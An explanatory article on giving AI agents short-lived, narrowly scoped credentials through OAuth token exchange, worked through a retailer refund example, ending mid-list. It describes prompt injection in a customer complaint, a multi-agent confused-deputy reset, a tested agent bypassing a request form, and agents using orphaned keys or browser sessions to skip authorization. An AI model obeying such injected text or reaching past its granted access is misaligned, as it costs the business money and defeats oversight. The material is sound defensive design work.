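# Temporary upgrades of AI agent credentials through OAuth token exchange

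## Why agents start with little access and ask for more

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software, such as looking up an order, sending an email or changing a record. Services that restrict access require a credential for these actions. In a temporary upgrade, the agent ordinarily holds a credential that permits very little. When a task requires an operation that this credential doesn't permit, the agent requests a second one from a central server. If the organization's rules allow it, the server issues a credential that permits only that operation and expires soon afterwards. These upgrades use token exchange, an extension to OAuth. OAuth is a family of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's protocols.

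Suppose a retailer runs a support agent for an employee, Dana. The agent's everyday token only lets it read orders, but it needs to refund £120 on order 4417, so it requests more access. Company rules let Dana refund up to £500 and the agent up to £200, and any refund above £50 needs Dana's approval. If the request passes these checks, the agent receives a token for this refund that expires after 60 seconds.

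### Roles, tokens and claims

OAuth was created because people were giving their passwords to programs that needed to reach their accounts. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the current draft revision of the standard, lists the problems this caused. A program with the password had far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The owner could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others.

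OAuth replaces the shared password with an access token, a credential that a client presents to a service to show what it may do. The client is the application making the request, here the support agent. The user (OAuth's "resource owner") is a person who can grant access, here Dana. The protected service (the "resource server") holds the data or performs the operation. At the retailer, this is the orders service, which also handles refunds. The issuer (the "authorization server" in the standard and a "security token service" in some products) validates tokens and issues new ones.

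An agent fits the client role without any change to the standard. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for identity standards, treats an agent that calls outside services as a client application like any other. One important difference, according to South, is that a click in an ordinary program clearly records what the person agreed to, while an agent has to infer this from free text, a forwarded email thread or a photographed invoice, and may infer wrongly.

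Many issuers write their access tokens as JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs. A JWT is a short block of named fields, or claims, with the issuer's digital signature attached. Anyone who holds an unencrypted JWT can read its claims, but altering one of them invalidates the signature, so the service can rely on the contents without contacting the issuer. The agent's everyday token might carry these claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Value in the agent's everyday token |
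|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the issuer | the retailer's authorization server |
| `sub` | the subject, the party that the token is about | Dana |
| `aud` | the audience, the service or domain for which the token is valid | the orders service |
| `exp` | the time after which the service must refuse the token | one hour after issue |
| `client_id` | the application that obtained the token | the support agent |
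| `scope` | the permissions that the token carries | `orders:read` |

The first four belong to the basic JWT standard, and OAuth specifications added the other two. A scope is a named permission, or a list of them. Jones and Hardt (2012) explain in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* that each authorization server defines its own scope names, with no central registry, so the retailer decides what `orders:read` means. The audience guards against what they call token redirect, in which an attacker takes a token meant for one service and presents it to another that wrongly accepts it.

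An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, with no further proof. Most of the risk comes from this property, which the token's claims do not show. If a copy leaks, the thief can do everything the agent could do with it.

In the design Hardt and colleagues describe, the issuer evaluates policy when it creates a token. If the token represents the authorized access, the service only has to validate it. Services then don't need their own copies of the policy, but the issuer has to approve access in advance. With a refund token that lasts a year, for example, the issuer authorizes that year's refunds before anyone knows what they will be.

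### The cost of standing privilege

Standing privilege is access that a party holds all the time, whether or not it currently needs it. Suppose the retailer gives the agent a permanent token that can refund any order, instead of a limited everyday one. This may cause no harm on most days, but the agent could misuse the token at any time, even if nobody has attacked it.

A developer's account in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes the error happening in an ordinary test, with no attacker or hidden instruction. The developer's team was testing an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried the permission system directly.

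Credential theft is the older concern. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. An agent that carries them across networks and tools adds more places where they can leak.

Another risk is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. It works because a language model takes in its operator's instructions and outside material as the same kind of text. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), contrasts this with conventional distributed software, where programmers fix the sequence of calls in code and keep untrusted data apart from the control logic. An agent uses both its instructions and untrusted data to decide its next step. Training a model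 to resist injected instructions helps, but if the agent permanently holds a token that can issue refunds, an attacker can steal money whenever that resistance fails. NIST's position is that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

Agents have already taken unauthorized actions. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's executive counts roughly 30 cases from training or evaluation that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half reached an outside party.

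An agent's tokens need to be narrow as well as short-lived. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, points out that short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked copy stays useful but do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. He also warns that a refresh token, which a client uses to obtain new access tokens, is "a long-lived secret by another name" when it sits beside a short-lived token. An agent that can renew a broad token at any time still has standing privilege.

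### The confused deputy

Prompt injection against an agent with real permissions is an example of a general security problem called the confused deputy. Biometric Update defines a confused deputy as a trusted component with real privileges that someone steers into using them for the wrong party.

Suppose the retailer's agent has its permanent refund token, and a customer complains about order 4417. The complaint includes a line, written for the agent, claiming that the company has already approved a £190 refund. The customer has no authority to issue refunds, but the agent does, and it treats the line as an instruction. The orders service checks the token and finds a genuine signature, the right audience and a scope that covers refunds, so it pays. Each check was correct, but together they established only that the agent had authority to issue refunds, not that anyone entitled to order this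 one had done so.

The same failure can spread across several agents. Itamar Apelblat, chief executive of the vendor Token Security, describes a hypothetical support pipeline in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy*. An intake agent reads a ticket from someone who says they have lost access to an administrator's account. It takes the account number from the ticket and passes a reset task to a second agent, which can reset any account. The second agent trusts the task because it comes from inside the company. Neither agent checks whether the sender has any right to that account.

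Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that can influence a decision from the authority to carry it out. A customer's message may be good evidence that a parcel arrived broken, but it cannot authorize a payment, however official it sounds. A sound design gets that authorization from a source the customer cannot write to.

The damage is also hard to find afterwards. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies in the United States and partner countries published joint guidance on agents. According to the trade outlet Enterprise Security Tech, it includes a scenario in which compromised agents approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. The log is even more misleading if the agent uses Dana's own login, because it attributes the refund to Dana.

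### One operation at a time

Zhou and Zhang argue that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone delegates authority to it, which makes it hard to issue exactly the permissions the task needs at the start. The support agent, for example, does not know whether the customer should get a refund, a replacement or an apology until it reads order 4417. A token that covered every possibility would again be broad. The initial grant therefore has to be wide enough for the agent to investigate, and something else has to control what it does next.

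Hence the two kinds of token. A baseline token is the low-privilege token that an agent holds by default. An escalation token is a short-lived token that permits a specific operation the baseline token does not. For Dana's refund the sequence runs:

1. The agent reads order 4417 with its baseline token and determines that a £120 refund is due.
2. It asks the issuer for a token that permits this refund, and identifies both Dana and itself in the request.
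3. The issuer applies the company's rules. The amount is within Dana's £500 limit and the agent's £200 limit, but above £50, so Dana has to approve it.
4. Dana approves, and the issuer returns an escalation token.
5. The agent presents that token to the orders service, which checks it and makes the refund.
6. Sixty seconds after issue, the escalation token expires. The baseline token has not changed at any point and still permits only reading.
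7. The issuer and the orders service keep records that connect the refund to Dana's approval.

The policy decision now comes just before the operation, when the order, the amount and the people involved are known. A thief who copies the baseline token can harm customers by reading their orders, but cannot move money. A copied escalation token allows at most one £120 refund on one order, and it expires in under a minute.

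Starting with little access reduces the risk from prompt injection but doesn't remove it, because a hijacked agent can still ask for more. If the planted line in the complaint leads the agent to request £190, the request goes to Dana because it exceeds £50, and she can refuse it. If the line leads it to request £45, the amount is within both limits and needs no approval, so the refund goes through. The retailer would need further rules on whether the order qualifies for a refund, or on how many refunds the agent may make in a day. Dana's approval also protects the company only as long as she reads what she approves, and NIST warns that people who face too many prompts learn to click "allow" by reflex. Biometric Update, summarizing NIST's October 2026 design principles, reports that stopping a confused deputy requires combining several measures: delegation, least privilege (no more access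 than the task requires), policy kept separate from the agent, and deterministic access decisions.

"Escalation token" is a descriptive term, and no standard defines it. It also sits awkwardly beside "privilege escalation", which in security usually means an attack; here the issuer grants the extra privilege on purpose. Its nearest relatives in standards and established practice are these:

- A transaction token, which an IETF draft defines, is a short-lived signed token that carries the identity and context of one transaction. NIST describes the work as a way to carry authorization context along a chain of people and agents, so that authority narrows as it passes from one to the next. The emphasis is on preserving context and limits, whereas an escalation token adds a permission that the agent's baseline token lacked.
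- Just-in-time access is the practice of granting a privilege when someone needs it and removing it afterwards. It comes closer in purpose, but it can equally mean an hour of administrator rights, which is much looser than one refund.

The US National Security Agency also recommends just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions, according to *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article on the site of the authorization vendor Permit.io.

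### How agents hold credentials in practice

Most of the evidence suggests that organizations are still some way from doing this. The best official account is NIST's August 2026 post, which draws on public comments and talks with people in the field. It gives no percentages, but it reports that people commonly give agents their own personal and workplace credentials, that long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get a prototype running, and that not all organizations use just-in-time access yet, even among those that have adopted modern security designs.

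The available numbers come from weaker sources. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as independent identities and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are fixed strings that give access to any program that presents them. The report cites both figures from one of the roughly 80 sources it reviews, some of which are from vendors.

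Token Security's research, which Apelblat discusses in the Help Net Security interview, found that 65.4% of agentic chatbots had never been used since their creation, though their credentials still worked. It also found that 51% of the chatbots' external actions relied on hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. The exact percentages deserve caution because the vendor has a business interest in the problem. Apelblat's explanation is still believable: a hard-coded key is the quickest way to make a demonstration work, and the person setting up the agent is often a business user who does not understand OAuth.

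### Access that never reaches the issuer

These habits matter because the upgrade pattern governs only access that passes through the issuer. If the orders service also accepts an old API key, and the agent finds that key in a configuration file, it can make the refund without requesting an upgrade. NIST notes that an agent with strictly limited authorization may still gain privileges by finding orphaned credentials or exploiting a vulnerability.

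Agents that operate a screen create a larger gap. South warns that an agent which controls a browser or another visual interface bypasses the authorization controls built for program-to-program access. If the support agent works inside Dana's logged-in browser, it can press the refund button itself. The orders service then receives a request from Dana's session, with her £500 limit, so neither the agent's £200 limit nor the 60-second token applies. An agent that runs on Dana's computer under her user account poses much the same problem. To close these routes, the retailer has to work outside OAuth, removing the old keys and confining the agent's environment.

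The issuer also cannot control data that the agent has already read. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it elsewhere. The baseline token lets the agent read customers' orders, and if the agent can also send messages without restriction, the issuer cannot keep that information inside the company by refusing later requests.

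## How a token exchange works, step by step

When the support agent does go through the issuer, it presents the tokens it holds and asks for a different one. The standard for this is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the IETF published in January 2020 as RFC 8693. (RFCs are the IETF's numbered specifications.)

### From security token services to OAuth

Token exchange comes from software that had to work across systems with different kinds of credentials. The software got the right token for each destination from a security token service, which it contacted through a protocol called WS-Trust. WS-Trust relies on XML and SOAP, but web developers were moving to JSON and simpler HTTP requests.

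OAuth suited those developers better, but in its usual flow a client can only exchange evidence of a user's authorization for an access token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) lets a client exchange one security token for another, possibly of a different type. Companies were already doing this in their own ways. A co-author's announcement on self-issued.info lists Box, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce among those using the pattern in production.

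In 2020, the typical client was a service rather than an AI agent. In the RFC's first worked example, a front-end service receives a user's token and exchanges it for a new one, valid for one minute, that it can use to call a backend. An agent can use the same protocol unchanged, because the client in an exchange is whatever program makes the request.

### The request

The agent sends an HTTP POST to the issuer's token endpoint, the web address where an OAuth issuer hands out tokens. The request can contain these parameters:

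| Parameter | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | yes | a fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange |
| `subject_token` | yes | the subject token, which represents the party on whose behalf the client asks (Dana) |
| `subject_token_type` | yes | the kind of token that the subject token is |
| `actor_token` | no | the actor token, which represents the party that will act (the agent) |
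| `actor_token_type` | only with an actor token | the kind of token that the actor token is |
| `resource` | no | the web address of the service where the client will use the new token |
| `audience` | no | the name of that service, as the client and issuer both know it |
| `scope` | no | the permissions that the client wants |
| `requested_token_type` | no | the kind of token that the client wants; otherwise the issuer chooses |

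The agent's baseline token can serve as the subject token, because Dana is its subject even though the agent holds it. The actor token must identify the agent. The agent can get one through OAuth's client credentials grant, in which a program authenticates as itself, with no user involved.

`resource` and `audience` both identify the service the client wants to call. A client often knows only the service's address, which it can send in `resource` so the issuer can find the matching policy. It can use `audience` when it and the issuer have agreed on a name for the service.

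The token type `access_token` means that this issuer created the token as an access token, in any format. The type `jwt` specifies the token's format, which the issuer needs when the token comes from somewhere else. The baseline token is a JWT, but the agent labels it `access_token` because the retailer's own issuer created it.

With line breaks added, and placeholders for the long encoded strings, the refund request looks like this:

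```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.retailer.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Authorization: Basic <agent's client ID and secret>

grant_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Agrant-type%3Atoken-exchange
&scope=orders%3Arefund
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Forders.retailer.example%2Fapi
&requested_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aaccess_token
&subject_token=<baseline token>
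&subject_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aaccess_token
&actor_token=<agent's own token>
&actor_token_type=urn%3Aietf%3Aparams%3Aoauth%3Atoken-type%3Aaccess_token
```

`%3A` and `%2F` are an encoded colon and slash. The `Authorization` line authenticates the agent as the client making the request and is separate from both tokens.

The scope `orders:refund` identifies the kind of operation. None of the parameters in the table has an obvious place for the refund amount and order number (£120 on order 4417), so the retailer has to send them in an additional field.

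### Validation, response and errors

Jones and colleagues require the issuer to validate each token by the rules for its type, but they don't set those rules or the policy that follows. For the refund, the retailer's issuer might proceed as follows:

1. It authenticates the agent from the `Authorization` line.
2. It validates the baseline token, checking for instance that the signature is its own and that the token hasn't expired.
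3. It validates the agent's own token in the same way.
4. It checks that this agent may act for Dana.
5. It uses the `resource` address to find the policy for the orders service, then decides whether to issue a token and what to put in it.

If everything passes, the issuer replies:

```http
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Cache-Control: no-store
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "access_token": "<escalation token>",
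  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 60,
  "scope": "orders:refund",
  "issued_token_type": "urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token"
}
```

The new token always arrives in the `access_token` field, even when it isn't an access token. The RFC keeps this name so that token exchange can reuse OAuth's existing response format. `issued_token_type` identifies the kind of token, and `token_type` specifies how the client should use it. Here, `token_type` is `Bearer`. It would be `N_A` if the new token couldn't serve as an access token.

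The issuer may leave out `scope` if it granted exactly what the client requested. If it granted something different, it must list the actual scopes. An agent that asks for `orders:read orders:refund` can therefore get a successful response that grants only `orders:read`, so it should check the list before telling the customer that a refund is on its way.

The response can also include a refresh token, though Jones and colleagues expect issuers to omit it when a client exchanges one temporary credential for another. The exchange normally leaves both input tokens valid, so the agent can keep reading orders.

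If the issuer refuses, it returns an error. Suppose the agent asks for access to the payroll service:

```http
HTTP/1.1 400 Bad Request
Content-Type: application/json
Cache-Control: no-store

{
  "error": "invalid_target",
  "error_description": "No token available for the payroll service"
}
```

The RFC specifies two error codes. The issuer returns `invalid_target` when it won't or can't issue a token for a service that the client named. It returns `invalid_request` when the request is malformed, when the subject or actor token is invalid, or when its policy doesn't accept one of those tokens. An agent that receives `invalid_request` can tell a malformed request from a policy refusal only if the issuer includes the optional `error_description`. This matters more for an agent than for a conventional program, because an agent may respond to an unexplained error by trying variations.

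The RFC has no error code specifically for a refund over the limit, although issuers may use other OAuth error codes. It also has no reply that means "waiting for Dana's approval". The exchange is one request and one response, so either Dana approves the £120 refund before the agent sends the request, or the retailer adds another mechanism to get her answer.

### Delegation and impersonation

The new token can describe the agent's relationship to Dana as either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the agent acts as Dana, and the token identifies only her to the orders service. With delegation, the agent acts for Dana under its own identity, and the token identifies both of them.

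A delegated token in JWT form has an `act` (actor) claim inside it. Leaving out the other claims, the refund token would contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

`sub` is still Dana, because the refund relies on her authority. `act` identifies the party using that authority. `act` holds only the actor's identity information, so an expiry time inside it would be meaningless. If authority has passed through several agents, nested `act` claims can record the earlier ones.

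An impersonation token would have the first line but no `act`. Jones and colleagues describe the impersonator as indistinguishable from the party it impersonates, within the rights the token covers. To the orders service, the refund would look like Dana's own, and it would affect limits and logs as if the agent had used her login.

Impersonation doesn't have to give the agent broad access, however, because the issuer can restrict the token to one service, one scope, a few seconds or a single use. This differs from giving the agent Dana's own login token. Keycloak's *Configuring and using token exchange*, the documentation of a widely used identity server, discusses that case with a user called Alice and a calendar app. If Alice gives the app her token, the app can use it at any service that accepts it, with all her permissions. The calendar service can't tell the app from Alice, and nobody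 has asked her whether the app may act for her. An exchange that ends in impersonation can limit which services accept the token and what it permits, but the calendar service still can't tell the app from Alice.

Delegation helps only if the receiving service reads `act`. If the orders service uses only `sub` to look up the refund limit, it will give the agent Dana's £500 limit even when the delegated token is correctly formed.

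Delegation normally requires an actor token. The RFC's appendix includes an example request with only a subject token and notes that such a request can't produce delegation. The resulting token has the same subject as the original and no `act` claim. Another identity server, authentik, which added delegation in version 2026.8.0, also records no acting party when there is no actor token.

Sending an actor token doesn't guarantee delegation either, because the issuer determines whether the new token identifies both parties. A client normally doesn't read the contents of its access tokens, so the agent may not detect a missing `act` claim. The retailer therefore needs to configure its issuer to include the claim and test that it does.

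### Who may become the actor

A valid subject token and a valid actor token prove only that Dana and the agent each have a current credential, not that the agent may act for Dana. For example, if a marketing agent at the same company obtained a copy of Dana's token, it could send that copy with its own genuine actor token.

The `may_act` claim addresses this. It sits in the subject token and names a party that is allowed to become the actor. For the refund, the baseline token would include:

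```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "may_act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
}
```

The issuer compares this name with the subject of the actor token. If they match, the exchange can go ahead, and the new token can carry the agent's name in `act` to record who used the permission that `may_act` gave. The marketing agent's name doesn't match, so the issuer refuses.

The `may_act` claim is optional, and an issuer can keep the same information in its own database instead. The claim covers only identity, so it can establish that the support agent may act for Dana, but it isn't meant to hold a condition such as "for refunds up to £200". The retailer has to enforce that limit elsewhere.

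### Stolen tokens and overly broad requests

Jones and colleagues let each deployment decide whether clients must authenticate at the exchange. They warn that without authentication, anyone who holds a stolen token can use the issuer to exchange it for other tokens.

Suppose an attacker finds the agent's read-only baseline token in a log file. If the issuer doesn't authenticate clients and also accepts requests without an actor token, the attacker can submit the baseline token as a subject token and ask for `orders:refund`. Because the token is valid and was issued for Dana, the issuer may grant the upgrade, particularly for a refund too small to need her approval. The attacker could then use the upgraded token to take money.

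Client authentication stops an attacker who finds a token in a log from exchanging it, unless the attacker also has the agent's credential. Requiring an actor token helps too, but less, because the actor token may be another bearer token in the same log. The safest client credential is one that never appears in the agent's files or in the text its model reads.

A legitimate client can also get more access than intended. If a request lists several scopes and several target services, the issuer treats it as asking for every scope at every service. This is the Cartesian product of the two lists, so *m* scopes at *n* services make *m* × *n* permissions.

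Suppose the agent needs to refund an order and check a gift card's balance. It requests the scopes `read` and `refund` for both the orders service and the gift-card service. Because the request can't tie a scope to a particular service, the agent has asked for four permissions when it needs only two, and one of the extras would let it refund gift cards. Specific scope names such as `orders:refund` reduce the risk, because the gift-card service probably won't recognize them, but using a separate exchange for each service avoids it. The issuer can also return `invalid_target` to reject a request that names too many services.

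### What the standard leaves to the deployment

"OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" standardizes the messages and a few token claims. It places no requirements on the trust model, which determines which issuers, clients and services accept one another's tokens. An issuer may accept only tokens it created, or also those of a business partner. The issuer also decides who may exchange which tokens, and whether the new token may permit more than the old one.

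This flexibility let the standard fit existing systems, but Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, from a company that makes software for building authorization servers, notes that the specification omits details that a secure exchange needs. Each implementer has to work them out. When a vendor advertises RFC 8693 support, a buyer therefore knows that the product can process the messages but not whether it would refuse the agent a £600 refund.

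### Three implementations

The differences are easy to see in Keycloak, in Microsoft's identity service Entra ID, and in AgentCore Identity, the part of Amazon's agent platform that handles credentials.

Token exchange was a preview feature in Keycloak for a long time. According to *Standard Token Exchange is now officially supported in Keycloak 26.2* (Graziano, 2025), it became a supported feature with that release. It accepts only access tokens that Keycloak issued, and only from confidential clients, which can authenticate with their own credentials. The client must either be the original recipient of the subject token or be included in the token's audience. Keycloak doesn't yet support the `resource` parameter, so the refund request above would have to use `audience`.

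The standard feature provides impersonation. Delegation is a separate preview feature that is off by default, and its documentation mentions AI agents as a use. For Dana, it would work like this:

1. Dana logs in through an application that requests the scope `delegation:client:support-agent`.
2. Keycloak checks that the agent is a suitable client and that an administrator has permitted it to act for her.
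3. Keycloak asks Dana for consent. It doesn't store her answer permanently, so she has to consent at each login.
4. Keycloak issues a token for Dana with the agent's name in `may_act`.
5. The agent exchanges that token together with its own. Keycloak compares the names and issues a token with `act`, but no refresh token.

If the agent leaves out the actor token, Keycloak rejects the request, because its standard exchange refuses any subject token that contains `may_act`. The agent therefore can't fall back to impersonation by omitting the actor token. However, an administrator can create a gap by configuring a client so that Keycloak adds `may_act` to its tokens without checking permission or asking the user. Keycloak has an additional policy that catches this, but the administrator has to set it up.

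Dana's consent in step 3 lets the agent act for her during that login session. She gives it before anyone has mentioned order 4417, so it can't count as her approval of the £120 refund.

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes an exchange with the same purpose but a different format. Entra uses an older OAuth extension, the JWT bearer grant, and has no `actor_token` parameter. Each agent has its own identity under a parent application called a blueprint. The blueprint authenticates to Entra and receives a token that identifies the agent. The agent then sends that token in the field for client authentication and Dana's token in a field called `assertion`. Because the client authentication identifies the agent, Entra can name both parties without an `actor_token`.

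Entra accepts Dana's token only if its audience is the blueprint. The retailer's baseline token would fail this check because its audience is the orders service, so Dana's application would have to obtain a separate token for the agent.

An Entra agent can't show Dana a consent screen itself, so an administrator has to approve its permissions on the blueprint in advance. In Microsoft's general on-behalf-of flow, however, if the target service requires another step, such as multifactor authentication, Entra returns the error `interaction_required` and the application sends the user to complete it. Multifactor authentication confirms who Dana is, which is useful before a refund, but she still hasn't approved the amount.

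Amazon made its version generally available in April 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange*, 2026). AgentCore sits between the agent and the company's identity provider. According to a post on the AWS security blog, it first issues a token that ties the user to the agent. The agent's code presents this token and asks for access to a service, and AgentCore carries out the exchange using either RFC 8693 or the JWT bearer grant, depending on the provider.

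In an example from AWS's *Supported authentication patterns*, an employee called Sarah asks an agent for a summary of her benefits. AgentCore exchanges her token for one that the HR application accepts, and the application returns only the records she is allowed to see. The developer writes no exchange logic and handles no client secrets, so an attacker using prompt injection has less to steal. Sarah gets no further consent prompt, which is convenient for looking up benefits, but the retailer would have to add its own approval step for refunds above £50.

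| | Keycloak | Microsoft Entra ID | AWS AgentCore Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request format | RFC 8693 | JWT bearer grant | RFC 8693 or JWT bearer grant |
| Tokens accepted | Keycloak access tokens: the user's and, for delegation, the agent's | a user token for the blueprint and a token that identifies the agent | the user's token, which AgentCore exchanges |
| Record of the agent | `act`, with preview delegation | `azp` or `appid`, and `xms_act_fct` | user and agent identities both in the new token |
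| Consent | the user, at each login | an administrator, in advance | no new prompt |

Microsoft's list of claims in Entra agent tokens doesn't include `act`. The agent's application ID appears in `azp` (`appid` in older tokens), which is also used for client applications that aren't agents. The `xms_act_fct` claim includes the number 11 when the actor is an agent. The user is identified in `oid`.

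Other products are closer to the RFC. WSO2 puts the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`, as does Auth0 in its on-behalf-of exchange. Strata changed the default from impersonation to delegation in a product that connects agents to tools, according to its release notes, *v2025.12.1* (2025). The IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), an individual's draft and not an agreed standard, proposes a common way to describe actors. The problems it lists include inconsistent records across token types and the need for services to infer delegation from the client's identity.

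This inconsistency could cost the retailer money. Suppose the orders service applies the agent's £200 limit when it finds `act` and otherwise treats the request as coming from a person. If the retailer moves from Keycloak's delegation to Entra, the tokens still identify the agent, but in claims that the orders service doesn't check. The service would then let the agent issue refunds of up to £500 and report no error.

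## Where the added authority comes from

The support agent can only read orders with its baseline token, but it exchanges that token for one that allows a £120 refund. The issuer uses the baseline token to establish who is asking and grants the refund permission on other grounds.

### Four limits on the new token

Set notation makes those grounds precise. The letters here are not standard, and no specification uses them. Treat an authority as the set of operations it permits, where an operation is an action on a particular order, for a particular amount, at a particular time. Then let:

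- *S* be the authority of the baseline token
- *R* be the request
- *U* be what the user, Dana, may delegate
- *A* be the agent's ceiling, the most that anyone may ever grant it
- *P* be what policy permits at this moment
- *T* be the authority of the token that the issuer returns.

Every exchange on Dana's behalf should satisfy this rule:

*T* ⊆ *R* ∩ *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *P*

The symbol ∩ keeps only the operations that belong to every set, and ⊆ means that everything in *T* belongs to the set on the right. The new token therefore can't permit an operation that falls outside even one of the four limits. The rule uses ⊆ instead of = because the issuer may grant less than the limits allow.

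Attenuation, which derives a token whose authority is a subset of the original's, adds a fifth condition, *T* ⊆ *S*. Escalation drops it.

The table below shows only the part of each set that bears on the refund. *U*, *A* and *P* also contain other operations, such as reading orders.

| Set | Action | Orders | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, baseline token | read | any | none | one hour |
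| *R*, request | refund | 4417 | £120 | now |
| *U*, Dana | refund | any | up to £500 | until the retailer changes her limit |
| *A*, agent | refund | any | up to £200 | until the retailer changes its limit |
| *P*, once Dana approves | refund | 4417 | £120 | 60 seconds |
| *T*, escalation token | refund | 4417 | £120 | 60 seconds |

*R* contains one refund and *S* contains only reads, so they do not overlap. Under attenuation, *T* must be a subset of both, so it must be empty. An issuer that only attenuates therefore cannot authorize this refund from the baseline token, regardless of the amount or who approves it.

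The escalation token permits a more powerful action than the baseline token, but on one order instead of all of them, and for 60 seconds instead of an hour. Its amount, £120, is well below the £200 maximum that the agent could get. The baseline token has no amount because reading moves no money. The orders service would refuse the escalation token if the agent used it to read order 4418.

Changing one figure at a time shows what each limit does:

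- **A £250 refund** is within Dana's limit but outside the agent's. Her approval doesn't help, because it changes *P* and not *A*. She would have to make the refund herself.
- **A £120 refund before Dana answers** is within *R*, *U* and *A* but not yet within *P*, which depends on the issuer's rules, the context and any approval they require.
- **A £120 refund after the retailer cuts Dana's limit to £100** is outside *U*, even if the agent obtained its baseline token before the cut. The issuer therefore has to look up the ceilings during the exchange and can't rely on figures copied into an older token.

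Other designs use similar formulas. *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), an article by the identity vendor Okta, describes effective permission as the overlap between what the agent may do, what the user may do and what the resource exposes. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines an agent's "authorization envelope" as the intersection of three factors: a user with access to the resource must have delegated authority to the agent, the agent must be working in a context where access is permissible, and the resource must fall within the delegation. Neither formula includes the token the agent already holds.

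Ibrahim and Li recompute their intersection at every access. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent can view an engineering folder as long as it also has an active session in the engineering department. It loses access as soon as the delegation expires or someone removes the session. A token keeps the result computed when it was issued, though Dana's limit is unlikely to change in the 60 seconds a refund token lasts.

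### The baseline token as evidence of identity

Token exchange fits this division of labor because, in "OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange" (Jones et al.), the subject token represents identity, and the new token's scope doesn't have to fall within the subject token's scope.

An agent needs one credential before it can request another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the bootstrap paradox. The paper resolves it by separating a bootstrap identity, which authenticates the running program, from the authority to act, which the issuer grants only after evaluating the user, the policy and the requested call. The retailer's baseline token provides slightly more than a pure bootstrap identity because it also lets the agent read orders.

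The same review lists privilege escalation as a threat, defining it as authority that grows instead of shrinking as it passes from the human to the agent and its tools. Dana's refund doesn't fit this definition, because authority shrinks at every step, from Dana's limit to the agent's and then to the single refund. It grows only relative to the token the agent already held. *T* exceeds only *S* in a legitimate upgrade, but exceeds *U*, *A* or *P* in an attack.

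When an issuer enforces attenuation, a mistake elsewhere in its policy can't give the agent more authority than it already had. Dropping *S* removes that limit, so an error in *U*, *A* or *P* can lead directly to a financial loss. However, an attenuation-only design requires someone to start with a token that covers everything the later steps might need. If the agent holds it, the retailer is back to standing privilege. The retailer therefore has to trust either the issuer to decide correctly each time or the holder of a broad token not to lose or misuse it.

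### Role assumption on AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) makes a similar choice. Its access system has roles, which are identities with their own permissions that other identities can temporarily take on. The caller invokes the `AssumeRole` operation and receives temporary credentials.

According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the role's policy determines what those credentials permit. When the caller uses them, AWS does not evaluate the policies attached to the caller's original credentials. The caller temporarily has the role's permissions instead of its own, so *S* does not affect the result. The original credentials matter because they identify the caller, and the role's trust policy lists which authenticated identities may assume the role, as AWS explains on its security blog.

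The caller can also pass a session policy to limit the new credentials further. The session gets only the permissions that both the role's policy and the session policy allow, so a session policy can remove permissions but never add any. In AWS's example, a role can list the contents of a storage bucket called `productionapp` and read, write and delete its objects. The session policy allows all of these actions except deletion, so the session can't delete objects.

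AWS has other limits on what a role can do. A bucket can have its own policy, and an explicit denial there overrides the role's permission. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, when an administrator has set both a permissions boundary and an organization-wide limit, both of them and the identity's own policy must allow an action.

AWS thus combines both ideas. Assuming a role can increase the caller's authority, while a session policy can only attenuate the role's. For a refund, the retailer could create a role that may issue refunds, let the agent assume it, and use the session policy for the details of the request. Two weaknesses would remain:

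- The session policy is optional, and whoever calls `AssumeRole` supplies it. If the agent makes the call itself, a hijacked agent can leave the policy out and get the whole role. AWS describes a safer arrangement in which one party obtains the credentials and passes them to another. A trusted program could make the call and hand the agent only the narrowed credentials.
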